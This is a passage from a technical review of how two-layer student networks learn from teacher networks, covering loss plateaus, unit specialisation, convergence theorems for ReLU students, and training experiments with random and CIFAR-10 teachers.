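This is 21.7 for $M=3$ and approaches $2\pi M$ for large $M$. The change does not affect the loss to first order, so the loss curve stays flat while the units are already separating. Once the differences are large, each student unit specialises in one teacher unit and its overlaps with the other teacher units decay.

The starting weights therefore control how long the plateau lasts. Saad and Solla used $\eta=0.1$ and started with overlaps below $10^{-12}$. To grow from $10^{-12}$ to order 1, an overlap must increase by about 28 factors of $e$, which takes a time of roughly 6,000. With 784 inputs, a random start gives differences of about $1/\sqrt{784}\approx0.04$, which need to grow by only three or four factors of $e$. In general, the escape time grows as the logarithm of $d$.

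A larger learning rate shortens the plateau, but the student can't reach the perfect solution if the rate is too large. When the student and teacher both have $M$ hidden units, the limit is $\sqrt3\pi/(M+3/\sqrt5-1)$, which is about 2.3 for two units.

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds a similar plateau in convolutional students, which apply one small filter at every position of the input. If the student's filter is longer than the teacher's, it can copy the teacher's filter at several shifts, and at first it overlaps about equally with each of these solutions. The time to escape the plateau again grows as $\log d$. When the filters have equal length, there is only one solution and the plateau disappears.

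### Spare units pick up noise when the readouts are fixed

Goldt and colleagues used the equations to study students wider than their teachers. They first used erf units and fixed every readout weight at 1. They assumed that the specialised units all behave like one another and that the spare units do the same among themselves, which reduced the system to eight equations for any $K>M$.

Without label noise, the student reaches zero loss with one copy of each teacher unit, and the spare units' weights shrink to zero. The loss could also be zero if two spare erf units with opposite weights cancelled, but training from random starts didn't produce this solution.

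With noisy labels, every example gives the weights a random push, and the student keeps fluctuating around the perfect solution. For a small learning rate and an orthonormal teacher, its final error against the noiseless teacher is

$$L_{\text{final}}\approx\frac{s^2\eta}{2\pi}\Big(K-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

For a teacher with two units, the bracketed term is 1.15 when the student also has two units and 4.15 when it has three spare units. The spare units therefore multiply the final error by about 3.6. With $\eta=0.05$ and $s=0.01$, the error rises from $9.2\times10^{-7}$ to $3.3\times10^{-6}$.

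A spare unit adds $\sqrt3$ times as much error as a working one. When the random pushes balance the gradient's pull back towards the solution, each unit adds an error of $\tfrac14\eta s^2$ times the average squared slope of its activation function. This average is $2/\pi\approx0.64$ for a spare unit, because its weighted sums stay at zero, where the erf curve is steepest, and 0.37 for a working unit. In a linear network the slope is always 1, and the same rule gives the $\tfrac14\eta s^2K$ that Goldt and colleagues derived separately.

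Lowering the learning rate reduces the final error but requires proportionally more examples. Even with $\eta=1/K$, the error rises with the number of spare units before it levels off.

Goldt and colleagues checked how far this result depends on their assumptions:

- Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, never improved a student with spare units.
- Averaging each update over up to 20,000 examples lowered the error, but a student of equal width still did best.
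- With MNIST images as inputs, and labels still from a four-unit teacher, the final error depended on width in the same way as with Gaussian inputs.
- With a fixed training set of 39,200 examples, used repeatedly, non-linear students did best at equal width. With only 3,136 examples, wider students did best.

The last check shows that the result holds only when training data is plentiful. A student as wide as the teacher has four units with 784 inputs each, so it has 3,136 incoming weights, the same as the number of examples in the smaller training set. The MNIST check measures the final error but not the overlaps, so it gives no evidence that student units match teacher units on images.

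### Training the readouts reverses the trend

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of an erf student, extra units lowered the final error. In one run, with two teacher units and five student units, two student units copied one teacher unit and three copied the other. The readouts in each group added up to roughly the teacher's. These are the duplicate groups that the zero-loss theorems allow, and here gradient descent found them from a random start. For a teacher with one unit, small noise and a small learning rate, the final error is

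$$L_{\text{final}}\approx\frac{\eta\,(s\,a^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K}.$$

Five student units therefore end with one-fifth the error of a single unit. Goldt and colleagues call this arrangement the denoising solution because the student averages several estimates of the same teacher unit.

The copies train on the same noisy examples and make similar errors, so averaging can't be the full explanation. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, measured this using a two-unit student and a one-unit teacher, with readouts fixed at 1. The parts of the student's two weight vectors that did not lie along the teacher's were strongly correlated. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step, reduced this correlation and lowered the final error, but it also reduced the cosine between the student's units and the teacher's.

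The same $1/K$ follows from a smaller effective learning rate, without averaging independent errors. If $K$ copies each have readout $a^*/K$, one update changes the group's output in proportion to $\eta\sum_k a_k^2=\eta\,a^{*2}/K$. The group therefore learns like a single unit with learning rate $\eta/K$, and substituting that rate into the one-unit formula gives exactly the result above.

Wider students also train more slowly. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, fixed the readouts at $1/\sqrt M$ in the teacher and $\sqrt M/K$ in the student, which lets several student units copy the same teacher unit. With two teacher units and four student units, two student units copied each teacher unit. In the noisy runs, the final error again fell roughly as $1/K$, so this benefit doesn't require trainable readouts. But the plateau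 lasted longer in proportion to $K$, and scaling up the learning rate with $K$ made the loss curves for different widths coincide.

Richert and colleagues also found that wide students converge more slowly after specialisation. With equal widths and no noise, the loss falls exponentially. When two student units copy the same teacher unit, they can deviate from it in opposite directions, and their errors nearly cancel in the output. The force that corrects a deviation $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta^3$, so $\delta$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt t$, while the loss falls as $1/t^2$. Training ten times as long reduces the loss a hundredfold but brings the copies only about three times closer to the teacher unit. The units can therefore match less closely than a low loss suggests.

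The equations don't guarantee that the student's units will divide well among the teacher's. In large students, Goldt and colleagues saw long plateaus where the units were unevenly distributed. The loss there is only slightly higher than at the denoising solution, so the gradient towards a better arrangement is weak.

### ReLU students share teacher units

ReLU students with fixed readouts behaved differently in Goldt and colleagues' runs. With two teacher units and five student units, no student unit switched off, and all of them kept some overlap with a teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues describe this as a lack of one-to-one specialisation.

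This is consistent with the zero-loss theorems. If every readout is 1, units that share a boundary can't cancel, so no active unit in a perfect ReLU student can have a boundary that the teacher lacks. For almost every random teacher with $M\le d$, the student can't have reversed units either, so every active unit must be a full-length or shortened copy of one teacher unit. A one-to-one match is one of infinitely many ways to divide the teacher units' lengths among student units.

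In Straat and Biehl's noise-free solution for three student units and two teacher units, one student unit copies the first teacher unit at full length. The other two point along the second, with lengths of about 0.49 and 0.52. An erf student in the same experiment can't split a teacher unit this way, because two shortened erf units don't add up to a full one. Instead, one of its units shrinks to zero.

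Goldt and colleagues trained their ReLU networks on noisy labels, so the theorems apply to those runs only approximately. Small entries in $R$ could come from student units that are short copies of a teacher unit, or from student units that point between two teacher units. Computing the cosines between student and teacher weight vectors would distinguish the two cases. Short copies are more likely, given Straat and Biehl's result.

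How a ReLU student divides the task among its hidden units also depends on its starting weights. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, chose starting weights that produced a specialised ReLU student and an unspecialised erf student, the reverse of the pattern that Goldt and colleagues had reported. To find the cause, they analysed a linear network with two hidden units, in which a unit learns faster if its readout weight is large relative to its incoming weights. If one unit finishes learning before the other has begun, it learns the whole task and the other learns nothing. If the two start alike, they share the task. The activation function limits which divisions of the task give a perfect fit, and the starting weights help determine which of those divisions training reaches.

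When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of ReLU students, the final error stayed about constant as the width grew. They suggest that this is because the students don't specialise, but the effective learning rate could also explain it. With equal, small learning rates in both layers, training keeps $a_k^2-Q_{kk}$ constant for each ReLU unit, and small starting weights keep it close to zero. The sum of $a_k^2$ over all the student units that copy one teacher unit then equals the teacher unit's readout times the length of its weight vector (divided by $\sqrt d$), however many copies there are. Extra ReLU units therefore don't reduce the effective learning rate as extra erf units do.

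Goldt and colleagues got a lower error with these students by fixing the readouts at $1/K$ and training only the incoming weights. The resulting network is also a fixed point when both layers are trainable, but training both layers from small random weights didn't reach it.

### Extra width barely shortens the plateau

More units mean more chances that one of them starts close to a teacher unit, so wide students might be expected to escape the plateau sooner. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* tests this for quadratic units with readouts of $1/K$. Near the plateau, each overlap grows exponentially without influencing the others. If the learning rate increases in proportion to $K$, and the starting overlaps have standard deviation $\epsilon$, the average relative drop in the loss is

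$$\frac{4\epsilon^2\,(e^{16t/M}-1)}{1+2/M-K/(K+2)},$$

where $t$ now includes the learning rate. The exponent contains $M$ but not $K$, so width changes only the prefactor. For $M=3$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, going from 3 to 30 student units shortens the time to halve the loss by about 5%, if the formula holds that far.

Escaping the plateau doesn't make a quadratic student specialise, because the student can match the teacher perfectly with any rotation of the teacher's units. It converges to the perfect solution closest to its random starting weights, so those weights determine how it mixes the teacher's units.

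Dropout can prevent the student from ever leaving the plateau and specialising. Mori and Mignacco calculated that, for erf units, equal teacher and student widths, and a small learning rate, the plateau becomes stable if the probability of keeping each unit active falls below a threshold.

### Where the equations stop applying

The derivation requires the weighted sums of the inputs to be Gaussian. Sums over many inputs are often close to Gaussian even when the inputs aren't, which may be why the MNIST check worked. But real inputs also vary much more in some directions than in others, and then one set of overlaps can't describe training. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) extends the method to inputs whose variances follow a power law, using a series of overlap matrices. It again finds a symmetric plateau with an exponential escape.

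The requirement for fresh examples is harder to relax, because the weights already depend on any example that training reuses. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, point out that the weighted sums stop being Gaussian when the training set's size is proportional to $d$. The course of training then depends on which examples the set contains, and the overlaps alone no longer predict it.

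The third limit is width, because the number of equations grows roughly as $K^2+KM$ and the theorem assumes $K$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. According to *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), the standard description becomes inconsistent once $K$ reaches $d$, because there are then more overlaps than independent weights.

In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) let the width grow in proportion to $d$ and track the distribution of the overlaps rather than each overlap. The student and teacher have the same width, and their readouts are fixed at the same value. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function, then the quadratic part. At that point its incoming weights match the teacher's only up to a rotation that mixes the units, and every individual overlap is still about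 $1/\sqrt d$. With ReLU, the loss plateaus at this stage. Erf and tanh have no quadratic part, so networks that use them skip the second stage.

Specialisation comes last, after about $K^r/(\log K)^{r-2}$ examples, Zhou and colleagues estimate. Here $r$ is the lowest degree above two in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials for Gaussian inputs. Since $r$ is 3 for erf and 4 for ReLU, doubling both the width and the input dimension multiplies the number of examples by roughly 8 for erf and 16 for ReLU, ignoring the logarithms. In simulations with up to 560 units and a constant learning rate, the units specialised sooner, after about $K^{1+r/2}$ examples up to logarithms. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the quadratic part the student has already learned, which reduces the noise in later updates. Their theory doesn't yet cover students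 wider than the teacher.

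## Proofs that gradient descent reaches the teacher

A convergence theorem proves that a given training rule, started from any weights in a given set, ends at zero loss. Every such theorem so far for ReLU teachers with several units has a limitation. Some require favourable starting weights or an enormous width, some change the training rule, and one covers only two units.

No guarantee for equal-width students can cover every starting point, because a student that starts close enough to one of Safran and Shamir's spurious minima stays there. For the three-unit teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, the same is true of students of every width.

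### Starts that already favour the right teacher units

Tian and colleagues make the strongest assumption about initialization. In their theorem for wide students, they assume that $M$ of the student units each start at a small angle to a different teacher unit, and that the other $K-M$ start far from every teacher unit. The close units then converge exponentially fast to their teacher units, and the readouts of the others shrink exponentially fast to zero.

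The main condition is that teacher units rarely fire together, meaning that few inputs switch on two of them at once. The leftover student units must also rarely fire together with the teacher units or with each other. The gradient-flow equation for a readout weight shows why this matters. Writing $h$ for activations,

$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=\sum_m a^*_m\langle h_k h^*_m\rangle-\sum_l a_l\langle h_k h_l\rangle .$$

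For a leftover unit $k$, every average in the equation is small except $\langle h_k^2\rangle$. The equation reduces to $da_k/dt\approx-\langle h_k^2\rangle a_k$, so the readout decays exponentially. The gradient on a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its readout, so these weights also soon stop changing as the readout shrinks. For a close unit, the average product with its own teacher unit is large as well, and this term pulls its readout towards the teacher's.

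ReLU units without biases don't meet the condition. Each fires on half of Gaussian inputs, and two at right angles fire together on a quarter, so they fire together half as often as each fires overall. In the companion theorem for equal widths, this ratio must be below $1/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of teacher units. For a teacher with 10 units, the limit is one-ninth. Units at right angles meet it only if each fires on fewer than one-ninth of the inputs, which takes a bias of about −1.22 or lower for incoming weights of length 1. The proof also replaces the average of a product in the gradient with a product of averages, so it describes an approximation to gradient descent.

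Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, assume less about the start and use plain gradient descent. Their student units don't have to be close to teacher units, but each must lean clearly towards one of them and be almost at right angles to the rest. The teacher's units are orthogonal ReLUs of equal length, every readout is 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. Each teacher unit must also attract between one-third and three times its even share of the student units. From very small starting weights, training then goes through three phases:

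1. **Alignment.** The student's output is still negligible, so each update adds a little of the teacher's weight vectors to each student unit. Because the student's vectors are so short, they turn quickly, and each one ends up almost parallel to its favoured teacher unit.
2. **Growth.** The student units around each teacher unit lengthen until their combined length along it nearly equals the teacher unit's length. The shortfall shrinks exponentially.
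3. **Local convergence.** The remaining loss after $T$ further steps is at most of order $M^{12}\lVert w^*\rVert^2/(\eta T)^3$.

No student unit vanishes. Each becomes a shortened copy of one teacher unit, with a final length between 1/4 and 4 times an even share.

A random start in many dimensions doesn't usually satisfy the first assumption, because each student unit is almost at right angles to every teacher unit. The assumption determines in advance which student unit will learn which teacher unit, so the proof skips the plateau during which this is normally determined. Zhu and colleagues call this the main weakness of their result and leave the general case open. The theorem also requires a learning rate below some power of $K^{-M^2}$. For 4 teacher units and 20 student units, $K^{-M^2}$ is about $10^{-21}$, while their simulations of that case used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$.

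### Random starts with a penalty on the weights

Two other results allow random starts but add a penalty on large weights to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_k |a_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert .$$

Training shrinks units that add to the penalty without improving the fit, such as those in a zero group with readouts of 3 and −3. Weight decay on both layers has almost the same effect, because for a fixed product $|a_k|\lVert w_k\rVert$, the minimum of $a_k^2+\lVert w_k\rVert^2$ is twice the product, reached when $|a_k|=\lVert w_k\rVert$.

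*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2021) studies a teacher with orthogonal ReLU units and positive readouts, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. It proves that, with enough examples and a small enough $\lambda$, the penalised loss has a single best solution. This solution uses exactly $M$ directions, each within a distance of order $\lambda\sqrt M$ of a teacher unit's direction.

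One way to prove that gradient descent reaches the teacher is to use the mean-field view of a wide network, which treats the student as a distribution of units over all possible directions. The output is linear in this distribution, so the loss is a convex function of it, even though the loss isn't convex in the individual weights. Gradient descent on the distribution can then find the best solution, as long as some student units start near each teacher direction. This is easiest to guarantee with infinitely many units, and the difficulty is proving it for a finite number.

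Akiyama and Suzuki's theorem requires at least $C\,e^{1/\alpha^2}/\alpha$ student units, where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets the step size. For $\alpha=0.1$ this is about $10^{44}$ times $C$. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than a multiple of $\lambda^2$, recovering the teacher more accurately requires an even wider student. The theorem also assumes a modified training rule, in which each unit's step size depends on the sizes of its incoming weights and readout. In their simulation, 100 student units were enough to learn 5 teacher units in 5 dimensions, so the enormous width requirement probably comes from the method of proof.

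The width in Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, depends only on the teacher, however small the final loss has to be. They allow readouts of either sign, and the teacher's units don't have to be orthogonal. The units must differ by some minimum angle and lie in a space of $r$ dimensions, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The student has an extra constant and a linear term, and training on Gaussian inputs has three stages:

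1. After removing the constant and linear parts of the labels, take one large gradient step. This replaces each student unit's incoming weights by approximately a multiple of $Hw_k$, where $H=\sum_m a^*_m w^*_m w^{*\top}_m$. The new weights lie almost entirely in the teacher's $r$-dimensional space. With about $(1/\varepsilon_0)^{O(r)}$ units, at least one then lies within an angle $\varepsilon_0$ of each teacher unit.
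2. Keep the incoming weights fixed and fit the readouts, constant and linear term with the penalty above. This problem is convex, so it has no spurious minima.
3. Train all the weights by gradient descent with weight decay, and halve the strength of the decay each time training converges.

As the loss approaches zero, every student unit either aligns with a teacher unit or vanishes. The last stage needs only $K\ge M$, provided the loss starts below a threshold. The large width ensures that the first two stages bring the loss below that threshold.

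Zhou and Ge ignore the sign when they measure angles, so a student unit pointing directly away from a teacher unit also counts as aligned. Because the student has a linear term, the theorem guarantees only that the student recovers the teacher's boundaries, as with the skip connection in Zimmermann and colleagues' work. The second stage replaces the middle of ordinary training, when both layers learn together and the student units divide the teacher units among themselves. Zhou and Ge describe convergence in that period as an open problem.

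### Random starts without a penalty

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn many teacher units from small random weights, using a fresh example for each step and training both layers together. The student needs only on the order of $M\log M$ units. The teacher's units are orthogonal, its readouts are positive and can differ greatly in size, and the inputs are Gaussian. Each student readout is kept equal to the squared length of its unit's incoming weight vector.

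The main restriction is on the activation function, which must be even and have no linear or quadratic part in its Hermite expansion. The polynomial $z^4-6z^2+3$ qualifies and ReLU doesn't. With a lowest degree of 4, the time a student unit takes to learn teacher unit $m$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a^*_m\,c_0^2},$$

where $c_0$ is the cosine between them at the start. A student unit whose initial cosine is 20% larger than another's needs only 69% of the time. Almost all the progress comes in a short burst at the end of that time, so when the first unit finishes, the second has barely moved. The first unit's output then cancels the teacher unit's share of the error, and the second unit loses the signal it was following. The result is one student unit for each teacher unit, with the unused ones close to zero. This differs from the groups of copies that Goldt and colleagues found in erf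 students.

The formula also gives the order in which the student learns the teacher's units. If the readout of the $j$-th teacher unit is proportional to $1/j$, the twentieth unit takes roughly twenty times as long to learn as the first. For this activation, the number of examples needed grows as $d^3$ times a polynomial in $M$, divided by the square of the smallest readout.

ReLU is harder to analyse because its linear part pulls every student unit towards the average of the teacher's units. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where teacher and student each have two units. For teacher units of length 1 at an angle of up to 90°, it proves that every stationary point at which both student units are non-zero is either a perfect match or a saddle, which settles a 2017 conjecture of Tian's for those angles. Gradient flow on Gaussian inputs then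 reaches the teacher's units from almost every start, without a penalty or any condition on the size of the starting weights.

From small weights, both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher's units. If the teacher's units are at right angles, the student units approach a saddle where each has a length of about 0.76. The difference between them then grows exponentially, twice as fast in the plane of the teacher's units as in any other direction. For typical small random starts, the time the student units take to separate grows as $\log d$, as on Saad and Solla's plateau. The theorem that covers almost every start gives no time limit, because a student can pass arbitrarily close to a saddle and stay near it for arbitrarily long.

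This result can't extend unchanged to larger students with as many hidden units as their teacher, because spurious minima appear by the time the teacher has 6 units. A theorem for larger teachers would need wider students, and Li and colleagues report that existing proofs for wider students assume either that training starts near the solution or that the student has exponential width.

| Theorem | Teacher | Student width | Start | Training rule | Inputs | What the student recovers |
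|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | ReLU units that rarely fire together | $K>M$ | $M$ units near the teacher's, the rest far away | Simplified gradient descent | Averages of products factorise | Units; other readouts go to zero |
| Zhu and colleagues | Orthogonal ReLU units of equal length | $K\ge M$, both constant | Tiny weights, each unit leaning towards one teacher unit | Plain gradient descent with tiny steps | Gaussian, unlimited | Units, shared among copies |
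| Akiyama and Suzuki | Orthogonal ReLU units, positive readouts | At least $Ce^{1/\alpha^2}/\alpha$ | Random | Penalty; step size depends on the weights | Uniform on a sphere, finite set | Units, with an error that shrinks with $\lambda$ |
| Zhou and Ge | ReLU units in $r$ dimensions, a minimum angle apart | About $(1/\varepsilon_0)^{O(r)}$ | Random | One step, a convex fit, then decreasing weight decay | Gaussian, unlimited | Units up to reversal; the rest vanish |
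| Ren and colleagues | Orthogonal units, even activation of degree above 2 | Order $M\log M$ | Small random weights | Stochastic gradient descent with tied readouts | Gaussian, fresh | Units, one copy each; the rest stay near zero |
| Li and colleagues | Two ReLU units at up to 90° | $K=2$ | Almost any | Gradient flow | Gaussian, unlimited | Units |

### Extra width slows the final approach

Extra units can also slow training. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied a teacher with a single ReLU unit and students whose readouts are all 1. If the student has one unit, its loss after time $t$ is at most of order $e^{-ct}$ for some positive constant $c$. For students with two or more units and small random starting weights, they proved that the loss still approaches zero but only as $1/t^3$, with upper and lower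 bounds that match in their power of $t$.

The ridge calculation for a split unit explains the difference. Suppose the teacher's unit has incoming weights $w^*$ of length 1, and two student units have weights $w^*/2+\delta u$ and $w^*/2-\delta u$, where $u$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $w^*$. The student's only error is then the ridge along the teacher's boundary, whose average square is proportional to $\delta^3$. For small $\delta$, gradient flow gives

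$$L\approx\frac{4}{3\pi}\,\delta^3,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx-\frac{2}{\pi}\,\delta^2,\qquad \delta\approx\frac{\pi}{2t},\qquad L\approx\frac{\pi^2}{6\,t^3}.$$

The force pulling the copies together is proportional to $\delta^2$, so they approach each other more and more slowly. With a single student unit, a deviation changes the output over the whole region where the unit is on, so the force is proportional to the deviation itself and the loss near the solution falls as $e^{-t}$. Reducing the loss from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ takes a time of about 14 with the single unit and about 1,170 with the pair.

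Xu and Du extended this argument to any number of student units by tracking the distances between the parts of the units' weight vectors that are perpendicular to the teacher's. These distances shrink no faster than $1/t$, and the loss is at least a constant times their cube, so it falls no faster than $1/t^3$. The exceptions are starting weights that random initialization has zero probability of choosing, such as those where all the perpendicular parts point the same way. The proof requires the scale of the starting weights to be below a constant times $K^{-4226}$, which is about $10^{-1272}$ for two student units. Xu and Du didn't try to loosen this requirement, and in their simulation the loss also fell as $1/t^3$ from a starting scale of 0.1.

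The same formulas show that a low loss does not guarantee that the units are close to the teacher unit. At a loss of $10^{-3}$, the pair explains all but about 0.6% of the variance in the teacher's output, but each unit is still 15° from the teacher unit, right at Tian's threshold for a match. At a loss of $10^{-6}$, the angle is 1.5°. Training ten times as long brings the ReLU copies ten times closer to the teacher unit, compared with about three times closer for the erf copies of Richert and colleagues.

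Zhu and colleagues' upper bound for several teacher units also falls as $1/T^3$. The bound is loose when the student and teacher have equal width, because the loss surface then curves upwards in every direction around a perfect student and convergence is exponential in the final phase. In a wider student, at least two units have to share a teacher unit, so the ridge calculation suggests that $1/T^3$ is the true rate, though Zhu and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound.

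A penalty restores exponential convergence. The combined length of the two tilted copies is about $1+2\delta^2$, so the penalty adds about $2\lambda\delta^2$ to the loss, and the gradient of this term is proportional to $\delta$. This fits Akiyama and Suzuki's theorem, in which the penalised loss converges exponentially once it is low enough, even with many student units. But a fixed penalty shifts the solution slightly away from the teacher. Zhou and Ge remove that shift by reducing the weight decay towards zero, and their guaranteed training time to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

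### Guarantees for the function alone

Convergence is much easier to prove if the student only has to match the teacher's outputs. For quadratic units, Martin and colleagues proved that gradient flow drives the population loss to zero with probability one whenever $K\ge M$, starting from any continuous distribution. The teacher's units must be linearly independent but need not be orthogonal. The proof relies on every local minimum being global. An earlier proof by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues required at least as many student units as input dimensions. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds similar behaviour when the network's width grows with the input dimension. Above a threshold width, gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the regularised training loss, and the learned function no longer depends on the width. None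 of these results identifies the teacher's units, because a quadratic student's units can be rotated freely without changing its output.

The other large family of guarantees covers very wide networks in the kernel regime, also called lazy training. Suppose each of $K$ student units has a readout weight of magnitude about $1/\sqrt K$ and an incoming weight vector of length about 1. If every unit's incoming weights move by $1/\sqrt K$ in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by about $1/K$, and together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, moving each unit's incoming weights by 1%, which rotates them by less than 1°, is enough to change the output substantially. The activations hardly change shape during training, so the student behaves like a fixed set of random functions with adjustable coefficients. Its squared loss is then nearly convex in the weights, which makes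 the proofs comparatively easy.

*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) uses kernel methods to prove that gradient flow converges exponentially to a global minimum for many architectures, including deep and residual networks, when the network has enough weights relative to the training data. The theorem holds for any labels, whether or not a teacher produced them. It guarantees that the student fits the training examples, but not that it matches the teacher on other inputs or contains any of the teacher's units. In the kernel regime, the student's units are hardly more similar to the teacher's after training than they were by chance at the start.

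The size of the readouts largely determines which regime a wide student is in. In the mean-field regime, the readouts are about $1/K$, as in Akiyama and Suzuki's starting weights. Moving every unit slightly then changes the output very little, so the units have to move substantially to fit the teacher.

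## Training runs with random and pre-trained teachers

The convergence theorems don't cover the most common case, in which a moderately wide ReLU student starts from random weights and trains all its layers together, so evidence about it comes from training runs. Tian, alone and with colleagues, measured how closely individual student units match teacher units, mostly in students wider than their teachers. Sandbrink and colleagues counted how often students reach zero loss, and their detailed counts are for students with no more hidden units than their teachers.

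### Deep students ten times as wide as the teacher

Tian and colleagues built random ReLU teachers with 20 inputs, 100 outputs and four hidden layers of 50, 75, 100 and 125 units. The students had the same depth but ten times as many units in each layer, and trained on fresh Gaussian inputs. A second set of experiments used convolutional teachers with three layers of 64 channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of the input and counts as one unit. Each experiment ran with five random seeds, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread within every batch of examples.

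The mean best correlation rose towards 1 in the lowest layer and rose less in the higher layers. Batch normalisation helped, most of all in the convolutional students. Since a correlation between activations ignores the weights above a unit, Tian and colleagues also compared how student and teacher units affect the outputs through the layers above them. After training, the student units that correlated best with a teacher unit also tended to have the most similar effect on the outputs, which wouldn't happen if the resemblance were accidental.

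The earlier calculation implies that 500 untrained units with 20 inputs would score about 0.55 in the lowest layer by chance. That calculation assumed units without biases, but the biases here hardly matter because a teacher unit's bias is at most 0.5, while its weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 16. A score near 1 in the lowest layer is therefore far above chance.

The higher layers are harder to judge. The lowest layer matches best, and a larger pool of candidates can't be the reason, because the number of student units grows from 500 in that layer to 1,250 in the highest. But the match expected by chance also depends on how many independent directions the activity in a layer has, and no simple formula gives that number for a deep network. The chance level would have to be measured with an untrained student.

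When the convolutional students trained on a fixed set of inputs instead of fresh ones, their progress in matching the teacher's units stalled within a few iterations. Tian and colleagues attribute this to units that are active for very few of the examples.

Another experiment varied the students' width, using 32 smaller teachers with layers of 10, 15, 20 and 25 units and students 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 times as wide. Wider students matched more steadily and ended with higher scores, but those 20 and 50 times as wide as the teacher matched more slowly.

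The chance level affects these two findings differently. In the lowest layer, it rises from about 0.27 for an equal-width student to about 0.55 for one 50 times as wide, so part of the wide students' lead could exist before training. One way to correct for this is to compute the share of the available improvement that training achieved,

$$\frac{\bar\rho_{\text{trained}}-\bar\rho_{\text{untrained}}}{1-\bar\rho_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

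If an equal-width student finished at 0.80 and the widest at 0.90, for example, the shares would be 0.73 and 0.78, halving the lead. The slowdown remains after the correction, because chance raises the widest students' starting scores the most and so can't make them look slow.

### Strong teacher units come first

Tian's follow-up gives stronger evidence that width helps. It counted a teacher unit as matched only above the 0.95 threshold, which untrained units almost never pass unless the inputs have very few dimensions. The teacher had one hidden layer of 20 units, with the jth unit's readout strength proportional to $1/j^p$, and the match rates are averages over 32 random seeds.

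Strong teacher units were more likely to be matched than weak ones, and the gap widened as $p$ increased. Tian also tracked each teacher unit during the training of students five times as wide as the teacher. The strong units were matched early, while the weak ones remained unmatched for a long time. Wider students matched more of the teacher's units. Equal-width students, which have enough units to copy the teacher perfectly, were still stuck after 100 passes through the data.

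A short calculation shows how little a student loses by missing the weak units. If the teacher units' activations are uncorrelated, each unit's share of the variance in the teacher's output is proportional to the square of its readout strength. With $p=1$, the ten weakest units together account for

$$\frac{\sum_{j=11}^{20}1/j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{20}1/j^2}\approx 2.9\%$$

of the variance. A student could match only half of the teacher's units and still explain 97% of the output. The error that would attract a student unit to one of the remaining units is correspondingly faint. Ren and colleagues' theorem for a different activation function has the same order of learning.

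Because of the threshold, both of Tian's main findings hold after controlling for chance. The correlation also doesn't include the teacher's readouts, so strong and weak units have the same chance level, and the difference between them must come from training. Some of the unmatched weak units may only have needed more than 100 passes to be matched.

Tian plotted readout size against best correlation for a teacher with 10 units and students 1, 2, 5 and 10 times as wide. Readouts were small for units with low correlations and large for units with high ones. Training therefore seems to produce few units like the large cancelling ones in student B.

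Tian also trained deeper students, twice as wide as their teachers, on datasets of different sizes. Students trained on more examples had higher correlations with their teachers and lower error on new inputs, and the lowest layer again matched best. Tian's theorems don't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but the same pattern appeared with it.

The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. Tian added shifted copies of the training examples, and students reached a much lower error on new inputs when the copies were shifted along the teacher's incoming weights than when they were shifted along the input axes. The training error was low in both cases.

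### Teachers trained on photographs

Tian and colleagues repeated their experiments with their two CIFAR-10 teachers, which are about 55% and 86% accurate, again using students ten times as wide.

The students were often about one percentage point more accurate than their teachers, so they did not match the teacher's function exactly. A perfect imitation would make the same mistakes. Batch normalisation sped up the gain in accuracy but did not seem to speed up the growth in correlation. Overall, unit matching did not behave as it had with Gaussian inputs. Tian and colleagues suspect that the finite number of images is the reason, given the stall they saw with a fixed Gaussian dataset.

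Tian's pruned CIFAR-10 teacher was a convolutional network that had four layers of 64 channels before pruning. He set the students' widths relative to the number of channels left after pruning. Wider students reached higher correlations in every layer and classified more of the test images correctly. Pruning makes this an easier test than matching the original network, because it removes the weak units that students take longest to match.

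The chance level on images could be much higher than on Gaussian inputs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the overall brightness of a patch affects almost every filter. Two random filters that both respond mainly to brightness will have strongly correlated activations. In the extreme case where two directions account for nearly all the variation, the best of ten random units would typically have a cosine of 0.98 with a given teacher unit.

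A rise in correlation during training is still evidence of matching, because the student's own starting score is the baseline. The comparison between widths is much weaker without the scores of untrained students. Wide students' higher test accuracy is evidence that they match the teacher's function better, but it doesn't show that their units match better too.

### Success rates for three kinds of teacher

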